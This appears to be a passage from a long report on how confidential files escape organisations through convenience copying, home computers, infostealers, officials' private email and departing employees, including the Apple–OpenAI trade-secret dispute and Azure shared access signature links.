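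This kind of uncertainty disrupted the NSA's work. In a letter to the court, the agency's director, Admiral Michael Rogers (2018), wrote that the volume of tools on internet-connected devices had left it "with no choice but to abandon certain important initiatives". The agency also had to trace every document that Pho had exposed. The judge sentenced Pho to five and a half years in prison.

### The LastPass engineer's home computer

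In 2022 attackers stole customer backups from LastPass, whose software stores people's passwords in encrypted vaults. They got the last keys they needed through a senior engineer's home desktop. LastPass let staff open their work vaults on personal devices, so the engineer had broken no rule and the case is not strictly convenience copying. But it shows in unusual detail how attackers can use an unmanaged computer to get at a company's secrets. Most of that detail comes from the *Penalty Notice* (2025) of the ICO, the British data protection regulator.

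LastPass kept the backups in Amazon's cloud storage. To read them, a thief needed an access key for the storage and the encryption key for the backups. LastPass had encrypted the backup key, so the thief also needed a third key to unlock it. Attackers first broke into a software developer's company laptop and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories, one of which contained the encrypted backup key. LastPass believed the backups were still safe because only four senior engineers had the third key, which was in their work vaults.

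LastPass told Computer Weekly that the attacker went after one of the four because the company's own data centers were well protected. *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (Toubba, 2023), the chief executive's statement to customers, adds that the attacker used information from the first break-in to choose targets. The ICO, however, does not rule out two separate attackers.

The engineer's home desktop ran a version of Plex, a media streaming program, with a known and serious flaw whose catalog number dates from 2020. On August 12, 2022, the day LastPass opened its formal investigation of the first break-in, an attacker used the flaw to install a keylogger, a program that records typing, and captured the engineer's master password. LastPass also required a one-time code at login, but the attacker could skip that step with a stolen cookie that marked the computer as trusted.

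The engineer had linked a personal vault to the work vault, as many LastPass employees did, so one password opened both. The ICO notes that without the link, the attacker would have had to stay undetected until the engineer next logged in to the work vault directly. LastPass replaced the storage access keys between August 16 and 18. On August 20 the attacker exported the contents of the work vault, and LastPass realized only later what the export meant for the backups.

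The thieves copied backups until September 22. Amazon's monitoring raised an alert on October 15, but LastPass's security team did not learn of it for another 18 days because of confusion over who should handle it. The thieves took the email addresses of 1.6 million British customers and the encrypted vaults of 1.2 million. The ICO fined LastPass £1.2 million but has seen no evidence that anyone decrypted those vaults.

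The ICO concludes that restricting the vaults to company devices would have significantly reduced the risk. A company is unlikely to approve Plex for a machine that can unlock its backups. The ICO accepts that a managed device would not have guaranteed safety, since the first break-in went through a company laptop.

### Stolen logins in bulk

The LastPass attacker put a lot of effort into targeting one engineer, but attacks with infostealers require less. These programs collect saved passwords, cookies and form entries from any computer they infect, and criminals sell the results as "logs". According to *The Rising Role of Stolen Credentials in Cybercrime*, a blog post by Flare, a company that monitors such markets, the stolen logins can give access to company networks, cloud administration pages and private code repositories.

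For its 2025 edition, Verizon drew on more than 33,000 of these logs. About 30% of the infected computers had business software licenses, which suggests that employers owned them. Of the computers whose stolen data included corporate logins, 46% were unmanaged.

The 46% figure shows that many computers not managed by any employer hold work logins, and that thieves already have those logins. Some of these computers also hold work files, and malware that can read the browser's saved passwords can usually read the documents folder too. The figure does not mean that nearly half of unmanaged computers lose work passwords, or that they are riskier than managed ones. Comparing the two would require knowing how many employees log in from each kind, which can't be determined from the logs. The remaining 54% were presumably managed, so company devices are often infected as well.

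One stolen login can be enough to disrupt a company's service. ASIS International describes how an infostealer took a password from an employee of the telecommunications company Orange Spain. The password, "ripeadmin", was for an account with the organization that manages internet addresses in Europe, and the account had no second login step. An attacker used it to disrupt Orange Spain's internet service for three hours. SecurityWeek reports another Verizon finding, that 54% of ransomware victims had credentials in infostealer data. This doesn't show that the attackers used those credentials, since large companies are likely to have some password in circulation at any time.

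Known software flaws have replaced passwords as attackers' preferred way in, according to the law firm Mintz's (2026) summary of Verizon's 2026 report. This makes prompt updates more important, and on a home computer only the owner is responsible for them.

Pho told the court that he had not sent anything to anybody, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise. The LastPass engineer had the company's permission. Neither fact protected their computers from malware. Pho's intentions also did not reduce the harm to the NSA because, as Rogers explained, the government must often treat classified material as compromised once it loses control of it. An AI developer that found a checkpoint on a researcher's infected desktop would face the same problem, because even if it believed the researcher's explanation, it might not know who else had the weights.

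## Senior officials who kept classified material for convenience

Nghia Pho, the NSA developer who took classified files home, went to prison for five and a half years. Investigators have also traced classified or sensitive government material to the homes, private email and personal phones of much more senior officials, including a CIA director, an attorney general, two cabinet secretaries and two presidents. None of them went to prison. Their cases are good evidence about motive because inspectors general and special counsels can recover deleted files, question staff and publish what they find, while companies usually settle similar cases involving executives in private.

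### What US law treats as a crime

The outcomes depend heavily on what the person was thinking. Three provisions of the federal criminal code matter most.

| State of mind | Provision | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Willfully keeping national defense information without authorization | Section 793(e) | Ten years |
| Knowingly removing classified material, intending to keep it somewhere unauthorized | Section 1924 | Five years (one year until 2018) |
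| Letting defense information leave its proper place through gross negligence | Section 793(f) | Ten years |
| Ordinary carelessness | None | None, but the person can lose a clearance, rank or job |

Willfulness means, roughly, that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Gross negligence is just as serious under the law, but prosecutors almost never charge it. James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress in 2016 that the Justice Department had charged it only once since the law passed in 1917. Two years later, the department's inspector general reported that its prosecutors took gross negligence to mean conduct just short of willful.

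In *Statement by FBI Director James B. Comey*, Comey (2016) said that past prosecutions each involved some combination of clearly willful mishandling, exposure of so much material that it implied intent, signs of disloyalty, and obstruction of justice. People who copy for convenience may well meet the first condition, since they usually know the rule.

### Approved storage that went unused

John Deutch ran the CIA from May 1995 to December 1996. He wrote highly classified documents on Macintosh computers that the agency had set up for unclassified work. The computers were in his homes in Maryland and Massachusetts and in two offices, and one was a laptop. Technicians recovered 42 complete classified documents and 32 fragments, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Improper Handling of Classified Information by John M. Deutch* (2000). Some were Top Secret memos to the president.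 The computers had modems, and most had been online. Deutch's wife and another relative used the one in Maryland, and a housekeeper without a clearance had the burglar alarm code.

Deutch told investigators that he had grown used to working on an unclassified Macintosh in his previous job at the Pentagon. The DoD Office of Inspector General later found that he had kept a journal containing classified information in the same way there. He liked to be able to work from several places and carried his files between them on memory cards. When the CIA suspended his clearances, he said that working at home and on the road had been "absolutely necessary" (Government Executive, *CIA suspends former director's security clearances*, 1999). Convenience was not his only motive, as he also feared that CIA officials would read his drafts at night if he wrote them on the classified network.

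Deutch's staff had discussed installing a classified computer in his Maryland house. His executive assistant had tried one in the assistant's own home, found it slow and difficult, and sent it back, which may have discouraged Deutch.

The inspector general concluded that Deutch knew the rules and the risks. Staff had told him to keep classified work off these machines, and in 1996 he warned Congress about attacks on government computers. The agency found the files only because he asked to keep the computers after he resigned and it sent someone to inspect them. Technicians found 1,083 erased items on one of the memory cards he later handed over, and signs that someone had reformatted a second card three days after the discovery. Deutch said he had been deleting personal information. Nobody could establish whether a spy or hacker had copied anything.

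Attorney General Janet Reno declined to prosecute Deutch in April 1999. The Justice Department then reexamined the case, and the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that the department's reviewer was leaning toward a misdemeanor charge. Deutch agreed to plead guilty in January 2001, but President Clinton pardoned him before prosecutors could file the case.

Alberto Gonzales moved much less material. In 2004, as White House counsel, he wrote notes on a meeting with congressional leaders about a secret NSA surveillance program, and he took them when he became attorney general on February 3, 2005. That evening a security officer briefed him on storing such material and told him that the Justice Department's command center, one floor above his office, could hold it overnight. He took the notes home in his briefcase instead. The house had a safe, but he evidently didn't know the combination.

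Gonzales told investigators he didn't remember taking the notes home. If he had, he said, it was "of necessity", because he couldn't open the office safe that evening, and he might not have "felt comfortable" leaving them at the command center. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding Allegations of Mishandling of Classified Documents* (2008) rejected his suggestion that he hadn't thought of the notes as classified, since he had written "TOP SECRET" on the envelope. He later kept them, with 17 other highly classified documents, in an office safe that uncleared assistants could open. A room approved for such documents was about five doors away, but he said he hadn't known it existed.

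The inspector general found that Gonzales had broken department rules. He had already resigned over another matter, and the department's National Security Division declined to prosecute him. His lawyer said there was no evidence that any secrets had leaked, Fox News' *Lawyers* reported.

### A private server and a personal phone

As secretary of state from 2009 to 2013, Hillary Clinton did all her official email through a private account on her own servers. She said in 2015 that she had done it for convenience, because she thought one device would be easier to carry than two. She returned about 30,000 work emails to the State Department, and 110 of them, in 52 chains, contained information that was classified when they were sent or received. Eight of the chains contained Top Secret material. Very few of the classified emails were marked as classified, but FBI Director James Comey said that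 any reasonable person in her position should have known that an unclassified system was the wrong place for some of those conversations.

Convenience was a common reason for using private email at the State Department. In 2011 a former senior aide wrote to Clinton that the department's technology was so outdated that even senior officials used home email accounts to work quickly. The department's Office of Inspector General quoted that message in a May 2016 report and found that Colin Powell, a Republican predecessor, had also used only a private account. Records rules required both secretaries to hand over their emails when they left office, but neither did. Clinton turned over 55,000 printed pages in 2014, though the set was incomplete, and Powell had kept no copies.

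The inspector general also acknowledged significant differences between the two cases, including that the department's rules on outside systems had become much more detailed by Clinton's time. Her campaign responded that officials had known about her email and that nobody had found evidence of a successful breach (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2016). Comey agreed that there was no direct evidence of a breach, but he thought one was possible and doubted that a skilled intruder would have left traces.

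FBI director James Comey called Clinton and her colleagues "extremely careless", found no clear evidence that they meant to break the law, and recommended no charges. The Justice Department brought none. Its inspector general criticized Comey in 2018 for announcing his view without the department's approval, but found no evidence that bias had affected the prosecutors' decision.

On March 15, 2025, about two hours before US aircraft struck Houthi forces in Yemen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used his personal phone to send the number of manned aircraft and their strike times to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The chat had 19 members, including a journalist whom the national security adviser had added by mistake. Some of the details matched those in an email that the military command in charge of the strikes had classified as Secret.

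Hegseth has not said that he used Signal for convenience. He declined an interview and wrote in a statement that he had authority to declassify information and had prepared an "unclassified summary" for the chat. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) accepted that he had the authority, but found that he broke a department rule against using personal phones and unapproved apps for nonpublic information, and that he created a risk to US personnel. He was in a secure room at his residence at the time, with an aide whose job was to connect him to other officials over approved channels.

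Eight officials told the investigators that Hegseth had set up several other Signal groups and alleged that members discussed official business in them, News From The States reported. The inspector general recommended better training for senior officials but made no recommendation aimed at Hegseth himself. His spokesman called the result a "TOTAL exoneration", which Defense One (2025) disputed by pointing to the rule Hegseth had broken. He was still defense secretary in September 2026 and was running a leak investigation, according to CBS News' *Rep. Jason Crow says Congress hasn't been briefed on Hegseth leak investigation* (2026).

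### Papers that went home at the end of a term

Joe Biden's lawyers found classified documents from his vice presidency at a Washington office in November 2022, and more turned up at his Delaware home, including papers on Afghanistan in a box in the garage. He had also kept handwritten notebooks that covered classified subjects, which he used for a memoir and sometimes read aloud to his ghostwriter. Biden denied breaking the law and said the notebooks were his property, as earlier leaders' diaries had been theirs.

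Special counsel Robert Hur reported in February 2024 that there was evidence Biden had willfully kept classified material, but not enough to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Hur thought jurors might believe that Biden had forgotten the Afghanistan papers and had sincerely considered the notebooks his own. He wrote that he would not have brought charges even if Justice Department policy had allowed them against a sitting president.

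Mike Pence's lawyers searched his Indiana home in January 2023, after the Biden discoveries, and found about a dozen documents with classified markings. FBI agents found one more. Pence said he hadn't known the papers were there and took responsibility. The Justice Department closed the inquiry that June without charges. If he didn't know, this was a mistake rather than convenience copying.

The case against Donald Trump centered on what he allegedly did after the government asked for its papers back. A grand jury indicted him in June 2023 for willfully retaining defense information at his Florida club and for obstruction. Prosecutors alleged that he returned only some of the documents, had boxes moved before his own lawyer could search them, and suggested that the lawyer hide or destroy papers. Trump pleaded not guilty. He said that the Presidential Records Act entitled him to keep the documents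 and that he had declassified them, and he called the case political persecution. A judge dismissed it before trial in July 2024, ruling that the special counsel's appointment was unlawful, and the Justice Department dropped its appeal against him after he won that year's election.

Hur contrasted the two presidents' cooperation. Biden's team reported the documents, and Biden consented to searches and sat for an interview, while Trump, according to the indictment, refused for months to return what he had. Cooperation makes the claim of an honest mistake much easier to believe, though it doesn't undo an earlier offense.

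### Whether rank buys tolerance

FCW's *No charges in Clinton email case* (2016) reports that after Comey's statement that year, Paul Ryan, the Republican House speaker, objected that "No one should be above the law". Democrats have made the same complaint about Trump and Hegseth. The CIA's files contain better evidence for this complaint. A month before the Deutch discovery, the agency established that another senior official, ranked well below the director, had been writing classified documents on a home computer that was also used to browse the web.

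| | The other official | Deutch |
|---|---|---|
| CIA established the facts | November 1996 | December 1996 |
| Report to the Justice Department | December 1996 | March 1998 |
| First penalty | June 1997: demotion, reprimand, 30 working days without pay | August 1999: clearances suspended |

Deutch had already resigned, so the CIA couldn't demote him, but it could have suspended his clearances. Instead, it renewed a consulting contract that gave him Top Secret access. Two of his appointees, the executive director and the general counsel, oversaw the first inquiry, and the security investigators never got to interview him. According to Information Security News, the agency later reprimanded or admonished six officials but maintained that nobody had deliberately obstructed the inquiry. *Ex-AG Gonzales Mishandled Classified Info* (Totenberg, 2008) reported that similar mistakes had ruined the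 careers of less senior government lawyers.

The counterargument is that prosecutors need proof of intent whoever the suspect is, and that they charge senior people when they have it. Samuel Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, pleaded guilty in 2005 to taking classified documents from the National Archives, some of which he cut up. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, pleaded guilty in 2015 to keeping notebooks that he had lent to his biographer, and he admitted lying to the FBI about them. Both received probation and a fine. Pho's case also fits this argument, because he admitted that he knew the rule.

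Intent explains most of the decisions about criminal charges, including those on Clinton, Gonzales and Pence. It doesn't explain the decision on Deutch well, because he knew the rule, stored large amounts of secret material and erased files after the discovery. Rank seems to matter more for workplace discipline, which doesn't require proof of a crime. Comey noted that people who behave as Clinton did often face administrative sanctions. But Clinton, Gonzales and Deutch had all left office before investigators reported, and only the president could dismiss Hegseth.

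Rank can also make intent harder to prove. A senior official may have the power to declassify what others must protect, or may plausibly have left storage to assistants. If subordinates are too deferential to ask questions early, prosecutors later have less evidence.

### Powerful staff in other organizations

A company doesn't have to prove intent before it takes a copy back or withdraws someone's access. Similarly, under the Justice Department's rules, Gonzales's state of mind could affect the penalty but not whether he had broken the rules. Trade-secret law, by contrast, deals with misappropriation.

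In 2010, two information-management employees at the State Department raised concerns about Clinton's personal email system. Their director told them that lawyers had approved it and that they should not discuss it again. The inspector general found no evidence of that approval. Many companies have the same problem. An engineer who notices the head of research copying a checkpoint to a home workstation could get a similar answer, particularly if the head of research also grants exceptions to the copying rules. Someone who doesn't report to the head of research should approve exceptions and investigate breaches.

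Leaders also tend to skip routine steps. Secretaries of state never signed the form certifying that departing employees have returned official documents, because nobody asks the head of the agency to follow the exit process. The CIA did inspect Deutch's computers when he left, and discovered a practice that had gone on for his whole time as director.

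## Departing employees who keep work files

Most departures are less dramatic than John Deutch's, but every employer has to ask what work files a departing employee still has at home. While someone works for a company, a work spreadsheet in their personal mailbox is at most a breach of security policy, and their manager may even appreciate the extra hours they put in. After they resign, the spreadsheet still belongs to the company but is held by someone who may now work for a competitor, even if they never open it again.

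### What changes on the last day

Employment contracts often set different rules for current and departing staff. Apple (2026) quotes its standard agreement in the complaint it filed against OpenAI and two former employees in July 2026. The agreement lets staff use confidential information as far as their duties require, but when they leave, they may not take "any documents, materials, or copies thereof" that contain it. An engineer who emailed herself a test report in March to finish it at home could say that her job required it. If she still has the email when she resigns in June, she has probably broken the agreement, even though she hasn't opened the file since March.

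Employees leaving Apple must also hand in their laptops, phones and badges. An employer can list its equipment, but nobody lists the attachments in an employee's private inbox, and the employee may have forgotten most of them.

An employee who deletes work files shortly before joining a competitor may appear to be hiding a theft, and if a lawsuit is already likely, the deletion can count as destroying evidence. The safest course is to tell the employer about the files, but that means admitting to a breach of policy. Both thieves and people who copied files for convenience therefore have a reason to say nothing.

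Employees also keep their personal cloud accounts when they change jobs. If an engineer signs in to the same account on her new work laptop, the laptop may automatically download her former employer's files. The files are then on a rival's machine, although nobody decided to put them there.

### How many leavers take files

The largest measurement comes from Netskope, a security vendor. Its *Insider-Bedrohungen packen ihre Koffer mit Unternehmensdaten*, which seems to date from the early 2020s, analyzes anonymized records of 58,314 people who had left their jobs at some of the company's customers. Fifteen percent of them, about 8,700 people, moved data to personal cloud applications before leaving. Only 2% of the 58,314, about 1,200 people, moved files that broke a rule in their employer's DLP software. About 70% of the data this smaller group targeted was intellectual property or personal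 information.

The researchers also counted how long before the last day those 1,200 people moved their files. Subtracting one cumulative figure from the next gives the share for each period:

| Time before the last day | Share of files moved | Average share per day |
|---|---|---|
| Last 14 days | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 to 28 days | 25% | 1.8% |
| 29 to 49 days | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50 to 91 days | 10% | 0.2% |
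| Earlier | 6% | Not known |

The daily rate in the final two weeks was about fifteen times the rate two to three months before. But these figures are shares of files, so a few people who each moved thousands of files could account for most of the pattern.

The 15% includes the 13% of leavers who moved data without breaking any rule their employer had set. Much of that data may have been personal, so the 15% cannot be read as the share of leavers who take work files. The study also has no comparison group of people who stayed. Netskope's 2025 figure for all users was 31% a month. The two figures come from different years and methods, but together they give no reason to think that leavers use personal storage more than their colleagues do.

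This method is especially likely to miss long-standing convenience copying because the software looks for changes in each person's behavior. An analyst who has sent herself two reports a week for three years won't stand out in her last month. Netskope also left out USB drives, printouts and photographs of screens.

Surveys give much higher figures. In Symantec's 2013 survey, half of those who had left or lost a job in the previous year said they had kept confidential data, and 40 percent planned to use such data in a new job. Those answers cover files kept by any method and at any time, including attachments from years earlier, and they depend on what each person considered confidential. The survey probably comes closer to measuring what departing employees still have, while Netskope's study measures what they moved through the cloud.

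The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University studied insiders known to have stolen intellectual property and found that many did so within 30 days of leaving. That fits the timing Netskope found, but because the institute studied only known thefts, its cases can't show what share of people who copy files in their last month are thieves.

### What a trade-secret claim requires

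In the United States, a company that wants its files back can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal law, as well as under state law and the employment contract. The federal law has three main requirements, which apply to a model checkpoint on a former researcher's home computer roughly as follows:

| What the company must show | How it applies to the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| The information is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means | Likely for an unreleased model, but not for weights that the company has published |
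| The company took reasonable measures to keep it secret | Likely if few people had access, but harder to show if managers let staff copy checkpoints home |
| Someone acquired it by improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent | Disputed if the researcher copied it while employed and hasn't used it since |

Reasonable security measures don't have to be perfect. In its complaint, Apple lists confidentiality agreements, annual training, code names and access limited to people who need it, but also admits that a login fault let a former employee open its network storage for weeks.

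The third requirement is the hardest to apply to convenience copies. An employee who kept an old file can say that she acquired it properly through her job and has not used it or shown it to anyone. Her former employer can reply that breaching a duty of secrecy legally counts as improper means, and that she breached one by putting the file in a private account or by not returning it. US courts have disagreed about whether keeping a file is enough. The employee's argument is stronger if her contract had no term about returning copies, and weaker if she made the copy after accepting another job.

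Even if possessing the files doesn't prove a violation by itself, it can help the employer get a court order. Federal trade secret law allows injunctions against actual or threatened misappropriation, but a judge can't bar people from a new job merely because of what they know. A folder of the former employer's files is much stronger evidence of a threat than knowledge alone. An engineer who kept files without meaning any harm can therefore give her old employer a way to restrict her work at the new one.

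Breach of contract is usually easier to prove, because the company needn't show that the file was a valuable secret or that anyone used it. Apple uses this claim as its fallback in the 2026 case, arguing that its agreement protects any document that doesn't qualify as a trade secret. Apple (2025) claimed only breach of contract in its suit against another former employee, Di Liu.

The new employer is at risk if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone obtained the information improperly. A warning letter from the old employer makes it hard for the new one to claim ignorance.

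### Scale AI and the old files on a personal drive

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor and a former Scale manager, Eugene Ling, in September 2025. Scale alleged that Ling took more than 100 confidential documents, including material on its customer strategies, and tried to win one of its largest customers for Mercor before he left Scale.

Ling replied on X that he had old files on a personal Google Drive, had not used them in his new job and had meant no harm. He said he had offered to deal with the files, but Scale had asked him not to do anything with them, and he was waiting for instructions. One of Mercor's founders said the company had never looked at the files and had offered to have Ling destroy them.

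If Ling's explanation is true, this is a case of convenience copying in which he still had the files after he changed jobs. His explanation fits the facts both sides accept, since a manager who works from a personal drive will leave with files on it. But it doesn't answer the allegation about the customer, which doesn't depend on the files. Scale had a sensible reason not to want the files deleted, because the drive's records could show when Ling last opened each one, which would test his claim that he hadn't used them.

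### xAI, Xuechen Li and the limits of the new employer's liability

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. According to xAI, Li had helped develop its Grok chatbot, accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI stock and copied confidential files in July, shortly before resigning. The company said that Li admitted in a meeting on August 14 to taking files and trying to cover his tracks, and that it later found material on his devices that he hadn't mentioned. A federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

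If xAI's account is accurate, the timing and concealment make convenience an unlikely motive. But the account of the meeting comes from one side of a lawsuit, and an admission of taking files doesn't establish what they were for.

xAI sued OpenAI itself the following month, alleging a campaign to obtain its secrets by hiring its staff. OpenAI denied it and called the suit part of Musk's harassment of the company. Judge Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026, while allowing xAI to file an amended one. xAI had described what its former employees did, but hadn't alleged enough to show that OpenAI had encouraged them to take secrets or had used any. Hiring someone who took files is therefore not enough by itself to make a company liable.

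### Apple, Chang Liu and OpenAI

Many pages of Apple's complaint, filed five months after that ruling, concern OpenAI's own conduct. The complaint also describes several acts that, taken alone, look like ordinary convenience copying.

Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, left Apple on January 22, 2026, after eight years, to join OpenAI, which was developing its first consumer devices. Apple alleges that he didn't reply when it tried to arrange an exit interview and that he kept at least one company laptop. Within hours of leaving, he told a colleague who still worked there, "I still have another computer". In February he allegedly discovered the login fault, wrote to her that it was "so funny", and over several weeks downloaded dozens of files, including a presentation on how Apple makes and tests circuit boards. Apple also says he advised her on how to copy files without alerting the security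 team. She joined OpenAI in April.

The other individual defendant is Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that he emailed himself information about suppliers before leaving, and later asked job candidates to bring Apple components to their interviews. It says other departing employees sent engineering data to their personal email accounts.

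OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) gives a different account of Liu. It says that Apple employees asked him for help finding information after he had left, and that Apple often fails to cut off former employees' access, so they can still open files they neither want nor know about. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026) reported the same defense from OpenAI's lawyers, who said the accused worker was trying to help a former colleague. OpenAI also says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information.

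Some of Liu's messages, published by OpenAI, show how thoroughly work and personal storage can mix. Liu had kept work files in his personal iCloud account, and a colleague spent days copying them for the team, trying a 64-gigabyte drive and then a wireless transfer, while also handling Liu's exit in the personnel system. On January 27, Liu said the colleague could stay signed in to the account to get the files, but suggested signing out of his messages because his new company's business might show up on the laptop. The colleague signed out on January 31 and chose not to keep a copy. In March, when Liu answered another technical question in a group chat, one participant called it "highly irregular" and asked to leave.

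These messages support OpenAI's claim that Apple staff kept asking Liu for help. But nobody in them asks him to open Apple's network storage and download files himself, which is the conduct at the center of Apple's complaint. Helping his old team is a convincing reason to answer a colleague's question, but a less convincing reason to keep a laptop, if he did keep one.

The companies also disagree about whether OpenAI received a warning. Apple's complaint says it wrote to OpenAI in February about its concerns and never got a reply. OpenAI says Apple's lawyer emailed the wrong person after confusing two surnames. But the emails OpenAI published show that the lawyer wrote to its general counsel, Che Chang, under a subject line about former Apple employees retaining confidential information. Minutes later he sent Chang a second message thanking him for a phone call that never took place. The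 next day he explained that only the second message was misdirected, and that he had meant it for a former employee named Wang. By then Chang had asked Apple whether the lawyer really represented it, and Apple had confirmed that he did. Neither side seems to have followed up.

According to the lawyer, Wang phoned promptly after hearing from Apple and offered to cooperate in resolving any issues. Disputes over retained files can often end with a call like this, and outsiders rarely hear about them.

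### Eleven more leavers, and an agreed order

In August, Apple told the court it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had "retained or used" its information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. "Retained or used" covers both someone who forgot an old attachment and someone who designed a product from it. OpenAI complained that month of "vague accusations about other former employees". *Apple adds more allegations to its trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reported a more specific claim, that a laptop proves one former employee accessed and used Apple's files for OpenAI.

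OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Apple had neither shown that it owned a protectable trade secret nor plausibly alleged misappropriation (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026)). It also blamed Apple's working practices, saying that Apple encourages staff to use personal iCloud accounts for work documents, then escorts departing employees out so quickly that they may not have time to return devices and move files (Outlook Business' *OpenAI has rejected Apple's allegations that former employees misappropriated trade secrets*).

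On October 13, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents early and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken" (Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). The next day he said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, but he called its request to inspect every device holding its secrets a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer answered that OpenAI had only "a few bad apples" (Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). Even if all 11 additional leavers did what Apple suspects, they would be under 3% of the more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI. That figure is not a reliable rate, because Apple had not finished looking.

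The two sides then reached an agreement, which the judge approved on October 16. The defendants promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information, to preserve evidence, and to give Apple's expert copies of employees' devices and accounts that hold Apple information. The order made the injunction request moot, and the judge did not decide whether anyone had taken trade secrets (The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026)). Apple has since said that the court "ordered" OpenAI to stop using its information. The agreement did become a court order, but the judge made no finding that OpenAI had used any of that information.

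### The same accusation in the other direction

In mid-October, OpenAI told the court that a former employee, who had joined from Apple and returned there after six months, had sent more than 100 confidential files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. The files allegedly included images, manufacturing data and supplier information. He sent some just after midnight in Singapore on June 2, his last day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026). OpenAI also said he had presented its product plans to senior Apple managers.

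Apple replied that OpenAI had raised the matter on Friday, October 9, and that Apple had started looking that afternoon but by Monday had been "unable to locate any OpenAI confidential information". It asked for details so that it could search again. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device* (2026) adds that Apple has procedures to stop new staff from using a former employer's secrets.

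Both statements could be true. If the files are still in the man's personal accounts, a search of Apple's systems wouldn't find them, whether he kept them out of carelessness or for later use. The alleged presentation would matter much more, because it would be disclosure. OpenAI found the transfers four months after he left, through a forensic investigation that Apple's lawsuit prompted, and might never have noticed them otherwise.

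OpenAI filed counterclaims on November 27, now suggesting that the man may have joined in order to take the documents, and accusing Apple of pressuring suppliers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI also criticized Apple for encouraging employees to work on personal devices and accounts, making it hard to separate them when employees leave, and continuing to access them afterwards. OpenAI called this "a trap" that lets Apple accuse almost anyone who leaves.

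Apple denied the claims. It said its own case concerned deliberate theft and was "not about inadvertent retention of Apple information", according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). That distinction is reasonable, though Apple's August allegation about people who "retained or used" information seems to cover inadvertent retention too. OpenAI has its own difficulty, because it attributes files in its recruits' accounts to Apple's habits but treats files in the personal accounts of someone who left OpenAI as evidence of a plan.

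No court had ruled on either side's main claims by early December 2026. The judge was still considering OpenAI's request to dismiss the suit when the counterclaims were filed, and the court plans to hold a trial in July 2027.

### Reviewing what a leaver has copied

Verizon advises employers to review the recent activity of people with access to the most sensitive data when they resign, which fits this evidence well. In Netskope's figures, half of the rule-breaking files were moved more than two weeks before the employee's last day, so an employer that starts monitoring when it receives two weeks' notice will miss about half of them. Looking back 91 days would cover 94%, if the employer has kept its logs that long.

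If a company loses 1,000 people a year and they behave like those in the study, about 150 will have moved data to personal cloud storage and 20 will have broken a rule. A security team can talk to 20 people before they leave, while they still have reason to stay on good terms and can delete files with someone from the company watching. Six months later, the company may have to deal with them through lawyers.

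Walking employees out as soon as they resign prevents copying during the notice period. Apple alleges that OpenAI coached recruits on avoiding the "dreaded walk out" so that they could keep their access for two more weeks. But an immediate exit does nothing about files that have been in a personal account for years, and it removes the easiest opportunity to get them back. A company could instead cut off access to sensitive systems on the day of resignation and use the notice period to go through the employee's personal accounts with them, if they agree.

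Logs can miss files that a departing employee would disclose if asked. Suppose a researcher copies a checkpoint to a home workstation in the spring to test it over a weekend, then resigns in December. A review of the previous 91 days of logs would miss the copy, and even a longer review might show only a large transfer to an unnamed drive. Someone who copied for convenience would probably answer honestly if asked directly about model files at home, particularly if the company has promised not to punish people who return what they have. The company still needs the logs because a thief will deny having any files.

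## Sharing links that expose more than intended

Outsiders can also get at a company's files without anyone copying them out. An engineer can share a dataset with a university colleague by sending a link that opens it without an account or password. Anyone else who finds the link, in a forwarded email or on a public web page, gets the same access.

If the engineer wants to test a checkpoint over the weekend, she can create such a link on Friday, email it to herself and open it on her home computer. Monitoring software on her work laptop would detect at most a line of text going to a personal mailbox, because the 140-gigabyte download would go straight from cloud storage to her house.

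### What an Azure link contains

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, calls these links shared access signatures (SAS). Azure customers keep data in storage accounts, which hold containers of files. Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* describes three types of link. A service SAS opens data in one storage service, such as the one for files. An account SAS can open several services and allows more operations. A user delegation SAS depends on its creator's login, while the other two depend on the storage account's secret key.

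Each link is a web address followed by a string of settings. Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* includes a worked example with these values:

| Setting | What it controls | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Which kinds of storage the link opens | File ("blob") storage only |
| Resource types | Whether it applies to the whole service, containers or single files | All three |
| Permissions | What the holder can do | Read, write, list and create |
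| Start and expiry | When the link works | Eight hours on May 24, 2023 |
| Network addresses (optional) | Which computers can use it | Any |
| Signature | Whether someone with the account key approved the settings | A coded string |

The "list" permission is easy to overlook. It lets a stranger see the names of everything in storage, which they would otherwise have to know or guess.

To make the signature, the creator's software joins the account name and the settings into one text and combines it with the account key:

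signature = HMAC-SHA256(account key, account name + settings)

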